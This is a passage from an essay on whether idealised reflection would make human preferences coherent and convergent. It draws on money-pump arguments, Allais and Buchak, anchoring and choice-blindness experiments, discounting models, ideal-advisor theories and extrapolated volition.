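Another reply is that most people don't want their preferences to conflict. A person who notices that they keep paying for trades that return them to where they started can stop and spend the money on other things they want, so they have a reason to look for such conflicts. This is probably true of most people, but the reason comes from a wish they already had, and someone without that wish would not acquire it just by being incoherent.

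Grace later set out what would have to be true for the risk of loss to change someone. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she was the main author, lists four conditions:

- The person can detect the incoherence.
- A loss is likely enough to be worth their attention.
- The possibility of loss motivates them to become coherent, and does not convince them that losing money is good.
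- They can change their own preferences.

Full reflection would guarantee the first condition and might help with the last. It would not make exploitative traders more common or determine how the person responds to the loss. AI Impacts concludes that there is generally some pressure toward coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

### People who keep their violations after thinking about them

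Some people who know these arguments well say they have considered them and still violate the axioms, as Allais and Ellsberg claimed reasonable people would. In one forum discussion, a contributor wrote that transitivity seemed obviously right to him, but that he saw good reasons to reject independence, continuity and completeness. He said his own preferences violated at least independence and continuity, and he endorsed those violations as correct. He had been discussing this online since about 2011, and his views had not materially changed.

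His opponent refused to believe this without an example. The opponent expected any example either to prove consistent once they had worked out what the contributor ultimately valued, or to have consequences that conflicted with other things he wanted. A defender of expected utility would naturally reply this way, and it would be fair to test the reply case by case. The contributor's report is also weak evidence by itself, because he gave no example in that exchange and a person can hold a view for years out of stubbornness.

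But the contributor saw that, whatever example he gave, his opponent could reply that it did not reflect his real preferences and that more thought would reveal them. If defenders of the axioms dismiss every lasting violation in this way, nothing could count against their claim that reflection leads to coherence. To make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance what kind of reflection is enough.

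Buchak defends one such violation. She thinks people may decide for themselves how much weight to give the worst outcomes of a gamble compared with the best, just as they decide how much they value each outcome. Expected utility theory allows only the second of these decisions.

The strongest reply available to an expected-utility theorist is probably a money pump that Gustafsson directs at the Allais answers. Here A, B, C and D are the Allais lotteries again, and the person prefers A to B and D to C. A coin toss decides whether they get B or C. After the toss, a trader offers to change B into A, or C into D, for $10. The person would accept either offer. But a toss between A and D gives exactly the same chances as the toss they started with:

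| Before anyone knows how the coin lands | Nothing | 1 million | 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss between B and C | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Toss between A and D | 45% | 50% | 5% |

Someone who plans to accept whichever offer comes is therefore planning to pay $10 for chances they already have. Before the toss, the trader also offers to go away for $1. The person can see that refusing this offer will cost them $10, so they pay the $1. They could have kept the original toss for free by refusing every offer.

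This argument assumes only that people prefer losing $1 to losing $10 when the chances of each prize are the same, not that they should be neutral about risk. Buchak's formula implies the same preference. Gustafsson uses the same series of offers to argue against Ellsberg's preferences.

A follower of Buchak can respond by deciding before the toss to refuse all the offers and keeping to that plan. Gustafsson thinks this response fails. If the person still prefers A to B when the trader offers the swap, refusing means acting against a preference that already includes everything they care about. If they have changed that preference to fit the plan, they have given up the attitude they were trying to defend.

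A follower of Buchak can reply that they care about the whole spread of possible results, and that they judged that spread before the toss. Gustafsson's principle requires them to ignore how the coin might have landed but did not. This is close to the sure-thing principle, which they reject, so the argument will be most convincing to people who already find independence attractive. Still, it shows that someone who rejects independence must sometimes pay for nothing or sometimes refuse a swap that they would like to make.

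People who follow Buchak's formula are still better placed than people with cyclic preferences. Someone with cyclic preferences who is offered A, B and C together will like each option less than one of the others, so they have no best plan to keep to. Buchak's formula gives every lottery a value, so someone who follows it can always find a best plan.

### How strongly reflection favours each axiom

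The arguments support some of the axioms much better than others.

| Requirement | Cost of breaking it | Main way to resist the argument | Case that reflection would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Worse chances with nothing in return | Say that the description leaves out something you care about | Very strong |
| No cycles | A certain loss, if a trader makes the right offers | Deny that the loss outweighs the separate preferences | Strong |
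| Independence | A certain loss, if a trader makes the right offers around a chance event | Judge whole plans and keep to them | Disputed |
| Completeness | A possible loss that a simple policy prevents | Remember what you have turned down | Weak |

A person who wants more money and takes a dominated lottery accepts worse chances for no benefit, unless they also care about regret. This loss can happen in a single choice, without a trader to exploit the person. Misreadings probably explain many of the dominance conflicts that people in Ohio left unrepaired, and full reflection would correct those misreadings.

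The case against cycles is nearly as strong. Gustafsson's money pump for cyclic preferences does not assume completeness, and even the forum contributor who rejected the other three axioms accepted transitivity. In some cycles, though, there is a sensible reason for each preference. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar, so for his health he prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But he can taste a difference of two lumps, and he prefers three to one because he likes sweet coffee. On reflection, he might end the cycle by deciding how much health he would give up for sweetness, as the car buyer could with safety and price.

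Full transitivity is harder to defend than the absence of cycles. If the coffee drinker cared only about taste, he would be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but would prefer three to one. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson's argument against such preferences assumes completeness, so it is no stronger than the case for completeness.

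Independence has a similar problem. The money pump against the Allais answers does not assume completeness, but it establishes only a weak form of the axiom. The utility theorem requires a stronger form, and Gustafsson's argument for the stronger form assumes completeness and transitivity. Informed people also disagree about whether a choice should ignore what might have happened. Reflection would probably lead some, like Savage, to accept independence and others to accept a rule like Buchak's.

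The argument from losses gives a reflective person little reason to make her preferences complete. She can avoid every loss the pump could cause by remembering what she has turned down, and still have no preference between the egg and the album. No utility function would then represent all her preferences.

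## Whether reflection would lead to one value system

Suppose more thought did settle how the woman feels about the egg and the album, and she then repaired every other conflict anyone could show her. Her preferences would then be consistent. But most conflicts can be repaired in more than one way, so someone who started with the same preferences and repaired the same conflicts could end up wanting different things.

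### Three repairs for one cycle

Take a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Reversing any one of these preferences removes the cycle.

| Preference reversed | New ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

Each of the three repairs changes one answer and puts a different option on top. All three rankings are transitive, so transitivity gives the person no reason to choose one over the others.

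The order in which she considers the pairs can then determine which option she ranks highest. Suppose she settles one pair at a time and never reopens a settled pair. If she confirms A over B and then B over C, she has to put A above C, so A ranks highest. If she starts with B over C and then C over A, B ranks highest. If she starts with C over A and then A over B, C ranks highest. In each case she reverses her original preference on the last pair, so a friend who chose the order of the pairs could determine which option she ranked highest without telling her anything false.

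With more options, the first repair can make an even bigger difference. Suppose there is also an option D, and she prefers A to D, D to B, and C to D. If she begins by reversing her preference for B over C, no cycles remain, and her ranking is C, A, D, B. If she begins by reversing her preference for A over B, she removes the original cycle but creates another, because she now prefers A to D, D to B, and B to A. Reversing her preference for D over B removes the remaining cycles and gives the ranking B, C, A, D. So B ranks last after one series of repairs and first after the other.

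She could adopt a rule for choosing repairs, such as changing as few answers as possible. That would favour the first series, which needs one reversal, over the second, which needs two. But the same rule produces a three-way tie in the original cycle. She could instead give up her weakest preference. That would work for the original cycle if she knew which preference was weakest and would name the same one on another day. Transitivity concerns only which option she prefers, not how strongly, so she would have to find out the strengths in some other way.

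Often a person has a reason to resolve an inconsistency one way rather than another. In the forum post *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, Yvain imagines a man, Bob, who thinks ten years in prison is fair for a homeless man who steals $1,000. After forgetting this answer, Bob gives five years to a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000. Shown both answers, Bob will probably say that he was prejudiced and change them. Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting particular judgements and general principles until they agree. Yvain suggests that to reach it, Bob should keep whichever of his tendencies he endorses more strongly, here his belief that rich people should not get lighter sentences.

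That belief implies that the manager should serve longer than the homeless man, but not whether Bob should raise the manager's sentence to fifteen years or cut the homeless man's to two. One reader of the post proposed a stricter test, in which a person's judgements must also agree with those of a copy of the person who met the same cases in a different order. Two copies of Bob could each be perfectly consistent and still fail this test. There is some reason to expect failures, because the Cornell students became much more consistent but often settled on different answers in the two sessions.

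### Conflicts that a check of the axioms can miss

People can fix only the inconsistencies they find, and checking their choices against each axiom can miss some. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) shows that a finite set of choices can satisfy all the expected utility axioms and still fit no expected utility function.

Their simplest example is the Allais choices. Although these are the standard case of a violation of independence, checking each axiom against the person's two recorded choices would reveal no violation. Independence links a preference between two lotteries to the preference between mixtures of those same two lotteries with a third. C and D are not such mixtures of A and B, nor are A and B such mixtures of C and D. The two choices conflict only through a third choice, between a certain million and Q, the lottery with a 10/11 chance of 5 million,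 and nobody has asked the person to make that choice.

Lim and Strzalecki close this gap with a stronger axiom, strong independence, which concerns differences between lotteries. Moving from B to A adds 11 percentage points to the chance of 1 million, and takes 10 from the chance of 5 million and 1 from the chance of nothing. Moving from D to C makes the same changes. Under strong independence, someone who likes a set of changes in one choice must like it in any other, even when the changes are scaled up or down. The Allais answers violate this directly.

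Even strong independence can miss a conflict among three choices. Suppose a person prefers:

- $10 for certain to a 50% chance of $20
- $20 for certain to a 50% chance of $40
- a 25% chance of $40 to $10 for certain

If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires u(10) > ½u(20) and the second requires u(20) > ½u(40). Together they require u(10) > ¼u(40), but the third requires the opposite. Any two of these preferences fit some utility function, so a person who compared her answers two at a time would not find the conflict. Lim and Strzalecki prove that, to be sure of finding every conflict, she may have to check groups of choices as large as the number of different prizes, or all of her choices together if there are fewer choices than prizes.

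This difficulty is much greater for anyone who repairs conflicts one by one than for an idealised reasoner. Lim and Strzalecki show that a computer can efficiently test a whole set of choices by looking for utility numbers that satisfy all the inequalities at once. But we may learn very little about a person from finding such numbers. Lim and Strzalecki also prove that when an experimenter draws the prizes at random from a continuous range, some utility function will fit the answers with probability one, whatever the answers are. In choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, they found no violations of expected utility among 4,741 people. Some utility function would also have fitted the answers if all of these people had chosen the opposite.

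The test is harder to pass when it also requires people to prefer more money to less. Of the 2,035 people whose questions could have revealed a violation of this combined standard, 414 violated it. So a restriction on what people may want can rule out choices that coherence alone allows. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. On that view, whether two people agree after reflection depends on the reasons they start from.

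### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

A person's first answer may come from something irrelevant, and her later answers may then be consistent with that first one. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported six experiments on this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). In the first, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They said whether they would buy each one for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, and then named the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

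Students whose Social Security digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and nearly everyone valued a highly rated wine above an ordinary one. Students ranked the items sensibly, but how much they offered overall depended heavily on their Social Security digits.

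The other experiments used an unpleasant noise. It has no market price for people to remember, and everyone heard a sample first, so they knew what they were pricing. In one of these experiments, 90 students at MIT named the smallest payment they would accept for listening to the noise for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Some priced the shortest period first and others the longest. Their average answers were:

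| Length of noise | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups asked for more money to hear longer noises, so neither contradicted itself. But the students who priced the 100-second noise first wanted nearly twice as much for it as those who priced it last. Ariely and his co-authors had predicted this. They thought students had little idea what to charge at first and would therefore name a similar sum for whichever length came first, then adjust up or down from there.

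Practice did not remove the influence of the first sum people considered. In another experiment, 132 people priced the noise nine times after considering a payment of 10 cents, 50 cents or no particular sum. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40, and the two groups showed no sign of converging. When people bid against one another in groups of six to eight, the bids within each group grew more alike, but around a level that depended on the sum its members had first considered. Another 44 students considered 10, 50 and 90 cents in turn, in rising or falling order. The first sum affected their final price more than the last one did.

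Ariely and colleagues conclude that people remember their first decision and make later ones agree with it. They observe that somebody who remembered every past choice and accepted transitivity would never violate it, and so would pass the consistency experiments, even if the choices did not come from any earlier preference. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec later reported in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people sometimes have no prior sense of even whether an experience is good or bad, despite having tried a sample of it.

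The arbitrariness has limits, though. When the 90 students ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their starting number did not affect the ranking. They may have had a settled view of how unpleasant the noise was but no settled rate for exchanging it for money, which a utility function covering both would need.

Later attempts to repeat the effect have also had mixed results. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people in Amsterdam roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. Participants said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ioannidis and colleagues then compared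 19 studies. Starting numbers influenced people's prices when the numbers were informative or might have seemed so, but not when people could see that they were random. Social security numbers might have seemed informative, since about a third of participants in one earlier study thought theirs was.

Only a few of those studies used numbers that were obviously random, but this still weakens the claim that any arbitrary number can affect what people want. The effect of pricing the shortest or longest noise first is harder to dismiss this way, because it came from the students' own earlier answers, which they had no reason to treat as a hint from the experimenter.

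### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also build on a choice they never made. In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the first experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed 120 students pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the student had chosen it. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

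Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. The total including suspicions they voiced later was about 23% according to UCF's psychology textbook *Thinking and Intelligence*, and 30% according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Many participants explained why they preferred the face in their hand, and some mentioned features that only this face had. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, a comparison of the reasons people gave for real and switched choices found no significant differences in how certain, specific or emotional they were.

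The result extends beyond faces. *Magic on the Menu* describes a supermarket version in which shoppers tasted two jams or teas from containers that opened at both ends, and the experimenters secretly turned the containers over before the second tasting. Shoppers noticed no more than about a third of the switches. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a paper survey that secretly reversed two of each person's answers to moral questions. Of the 160 people who took it, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said minutes before.

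The effect of a false choice can also last. In a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues, a switch made people more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected when they saw the same pair again. In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to questions about politics. The 140 participants corrected only about half of the altered answers, and their attitudes were still shifted a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given arguments for the altered answer, and a second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* recounts similar findings about ordinary choices, where even a random choice makes people like an option more if they believe they made it themselves.

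Some participants probably notice more than they admit. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured people's pupils and found signs that they detected switches they did not report. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found in three experiments that people were more likely to mention a switch when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Participants who trust the experimenter may be too polite to object or assume they misremember. Low detection rates therefore overstate how little people know about their own choices. But politeness is a less convincing explanation when a change lasts a week.

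The 2018 result is a problem for the argument from reflection, because producing reasons for an accidental opinion made it last. Even an idealised reasoner with a perfect memory, who would not be fooled by a card trick, would start from the values an actual person already has, some of which the person may have acquired by accident and since learned to defend.

### A person with two discount rates

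A perfect memory doesn't help with conflicts that involve no mistake. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, describes a person who cares about two kinds of reward, long-term and short-term, and discounts them at different rates. The value of a long-term reward shrinks slowly the further away it is, while that of a short-term reward shrinks fast. At every moment, the person wants the largest total:

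total value now = sum over future days n of (a^n × long-term reward on day n + b^n × short-term reward on day n), where b is less than a

Suppose a woman values long-term rewards at a = 0.95 of their worth for each day of delay, and short-term rewards at b = 0.5. In ten days she can go to a party, for a short-term reward of 10, or stay home and study, for a long-term reward of 4. Today the party is worth 10 × 0.5^10, or about 0.01, and studying is worth 4 × 0.95^10, or about 2.4, so she plans to study. When the day comes, neither reward is discounted. The party is worth 10 and studying is worth 4, so she goes to the party.

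If delay reduced the value of both rewards at the same rate, the ratio between their values would stay the same as the days passed, and she would stick to her plan. Because the rates differ, she keeps making plans that she later abandons. Armstrong considers three ways to make her consistent.

She could permanently freeze today's values. Relative to a long-term reward, a short-term reward ten days from now would then always count for about a six-hundredth of what it would otherwise count for on the day. The ratio shrinks further for later rewards, so she would become consistent by giving up almost all short-term rewards, and within a couple of weeks she would in effect stop caring about parties, food and other immediate pleasures.

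Another way is to use the same discount rate for both. She would then prefer the party in ten days to studying when she looks ahead from today as well, by 10 to 4 before discounting. Short-term pleasures would dominate her long-term plans, which had mostly left them out.

Armstrong's remaining suggestion depends on how she sees her parties, which she may regard as a sin to stamp out, an indulgence to cut down or a quirk that makes her who she is. If she sees them as a quirk, she could look at how she lives in typical circumstances and adopt new values that would produce about the same mixture of work and pleasure, with less waste. This keeps both kinds of reward, but it treats the present mixture as a guide to what she wants, even though part of that mixture comes from the broken plans she was trying to fix.

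The computer scientist Vanessa Kosoy replied that freezing is correct by definition. Someone designing her future self should give it her current values, because she judges the design by them. This is a good argument on any given day, but it gives a different answer each day. If the woman freezes her values on the morning of the party, that party counts in full and every later one counts for almost nothing, so she will go out tonight and skip every later party to study. If she had frozen them ten days earlier, she would study tonight too.

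The two rewards and the two rates don't determine which of the three repairs she should choose. She has to rely on something else, such as the day she decides or the story she tells about herself.

### What a fully informed self would want

Several philosophers have tried to define what is good for a person as what they would want under ideal conditions. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the available information that bears on the desire. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels unwell and longs for milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk is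 hard to digest, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

Lonnie will reach the same answer however he learns the facts, but David Velleman objected in 1988 that this is not generally true. A person can take in the same fact as a statistic, a diagram or a film, and each may affect her desires differently. A smoker might be unmoved by a mortality table but give up cigarettes after watching an operation. Brandt tells people to represent the facts vividly but doesn't specify which form to use, and there may be no neutral one.

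David Sobel raised a different problem in 1994. To judge between lives, the ideal self must know what each is like from the inside. If she tries them one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. After twenty years as a celebrity, she cannot learn what village life is like for someone who has never left the village. Sobel considered letting her forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. He doubted that she could then weigh the lives fairly from a single point of view.

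Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no fully informed point of view may be available to a person. How a life feels depends on the temperament of the person living it, and nobody can be timid and bold, or devout and sceptical, at the same time. A being that could take in all these perspectives would be so unlike the original person that its advice might carry no special authority for her.

A defender of Brandt or Railton can require only that people have more information, rather than full information. Most people would rather decide with the relevant facts than without them, and on questions like Lonnie's, any sensible way of learning the facts gives the same result. With this change, the accounts still work for choices that depend on a factual mistake. The change helps less with a choice between two careers or two religions, where how a person learns about each may determine which one she comes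 to love.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how a person should choose among possible idealised versions of herself. One version might spend a thousand years alone with books, while another might argue with friends or live many different lives. If they disagree, she needs a reason to listen to one of them. She could ask them which process of reflection to trust, but each may recommend the process that produced it. If nothing outside her own attitudes makes one process correct, she eventually has to decide for herself. Carlsmith still thinks she can learn a great deal by imagining what these selves would say.

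In his 2004 essay on extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky wanted a powerful AI to act on people's extrapolated wishes "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", and to hold back elsewhere. He also wanted it to require more agreement to steer the world towards a narrow range of futures than to rule something out. The same rules could apply to one person's possible future selves.

For the woman with the cycle, the three possible rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. No pair of options comes in the same order in all three. If another option, E, came last in all of them, the provision would let her say that A, B and C are each better than E and leave the rest open. That is sensible advice, and it would stop her from doing something that all her future selves would regret. But although each ranking is coherent, the preferences they share have gaps, so no utility function represents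 them.

### Accepting any of several results

Someone who believes in idealised reflection can give up the idea that it has a single endpoint and still endorse the procedure. People often commit to a process without knowing where it will take them. A student choosing between history and biology may expect each to leave her with different interests, and be content with either result. Yudkowsky took this attitude when he accepted that a person's volition might settle into more than one self-consistent result. On this view, it doesn't matter that the order in which a person faces the conflicts affects the outcome, because she endorses the way she got there.

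One can test whether a person really holds this view by telling her about the results she did not reach. A student who asked for $2.01 to hear 100 seconds of noise could learn that she would probably have asked for more if she had priced the shortest period first. She might say that either price would have been fine, or that she evidently has no idea what the noise is worth to her and wants to start again. A small bonus would help to tell these reactions apart, because someone who accepts every result of the procedure should be willing to go through the conflicts in another order for an extra ten cents.

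It is easy to accept that the order of reflection affects the result when every possible result is harmless. It is much harder if Bob would sentence a man to two years in prison after hearing the cases in one order and fifteen years after hearing them in another. Bob may be satisfied with how he reflected, but the man can reasonably complain that his sentence depended on which case Bob heard first. Similarly, the woman with the cycle may accept an order that came about by chance but reject the same order if an advertiser chose it to sell her option B. She then endorses only some ways of setting the order, and she needs to specify which ones.

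A person may also change her mind about the other possible results of reflection once she has reached one. Suppose two copies of a person reflect on the Allais choices. One decides that she was too timid about the certain million, and the other that she was too bold with the long shots. Before they began, each would have agreed to accept either conclusion. Afterwards, the first may think the second needlessly cautious, while the second thinks the first reckless. They have good grounds for trusting the procedure if they remain content with each other's conclusions, but otherwise each had agreed to a process and now rejects one of its two results.

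The procedure also needs a defence, since there are many ways to reflect and a person again faces Carlsmith's problem of choosing among them. She might respond by accepting any result of any reasonable procedure. That makes her position easier to hold, but the range of results she must accept grows with every procedure she counts as reasonable. It also abandons the "CEV hypothesis" of a single utility function for each person. She can still claim that she would end up with some coherent set of values and would not object to having reached it. But she cannot find out whether she would say the same about the other sets, because she would have to have reached them instead.
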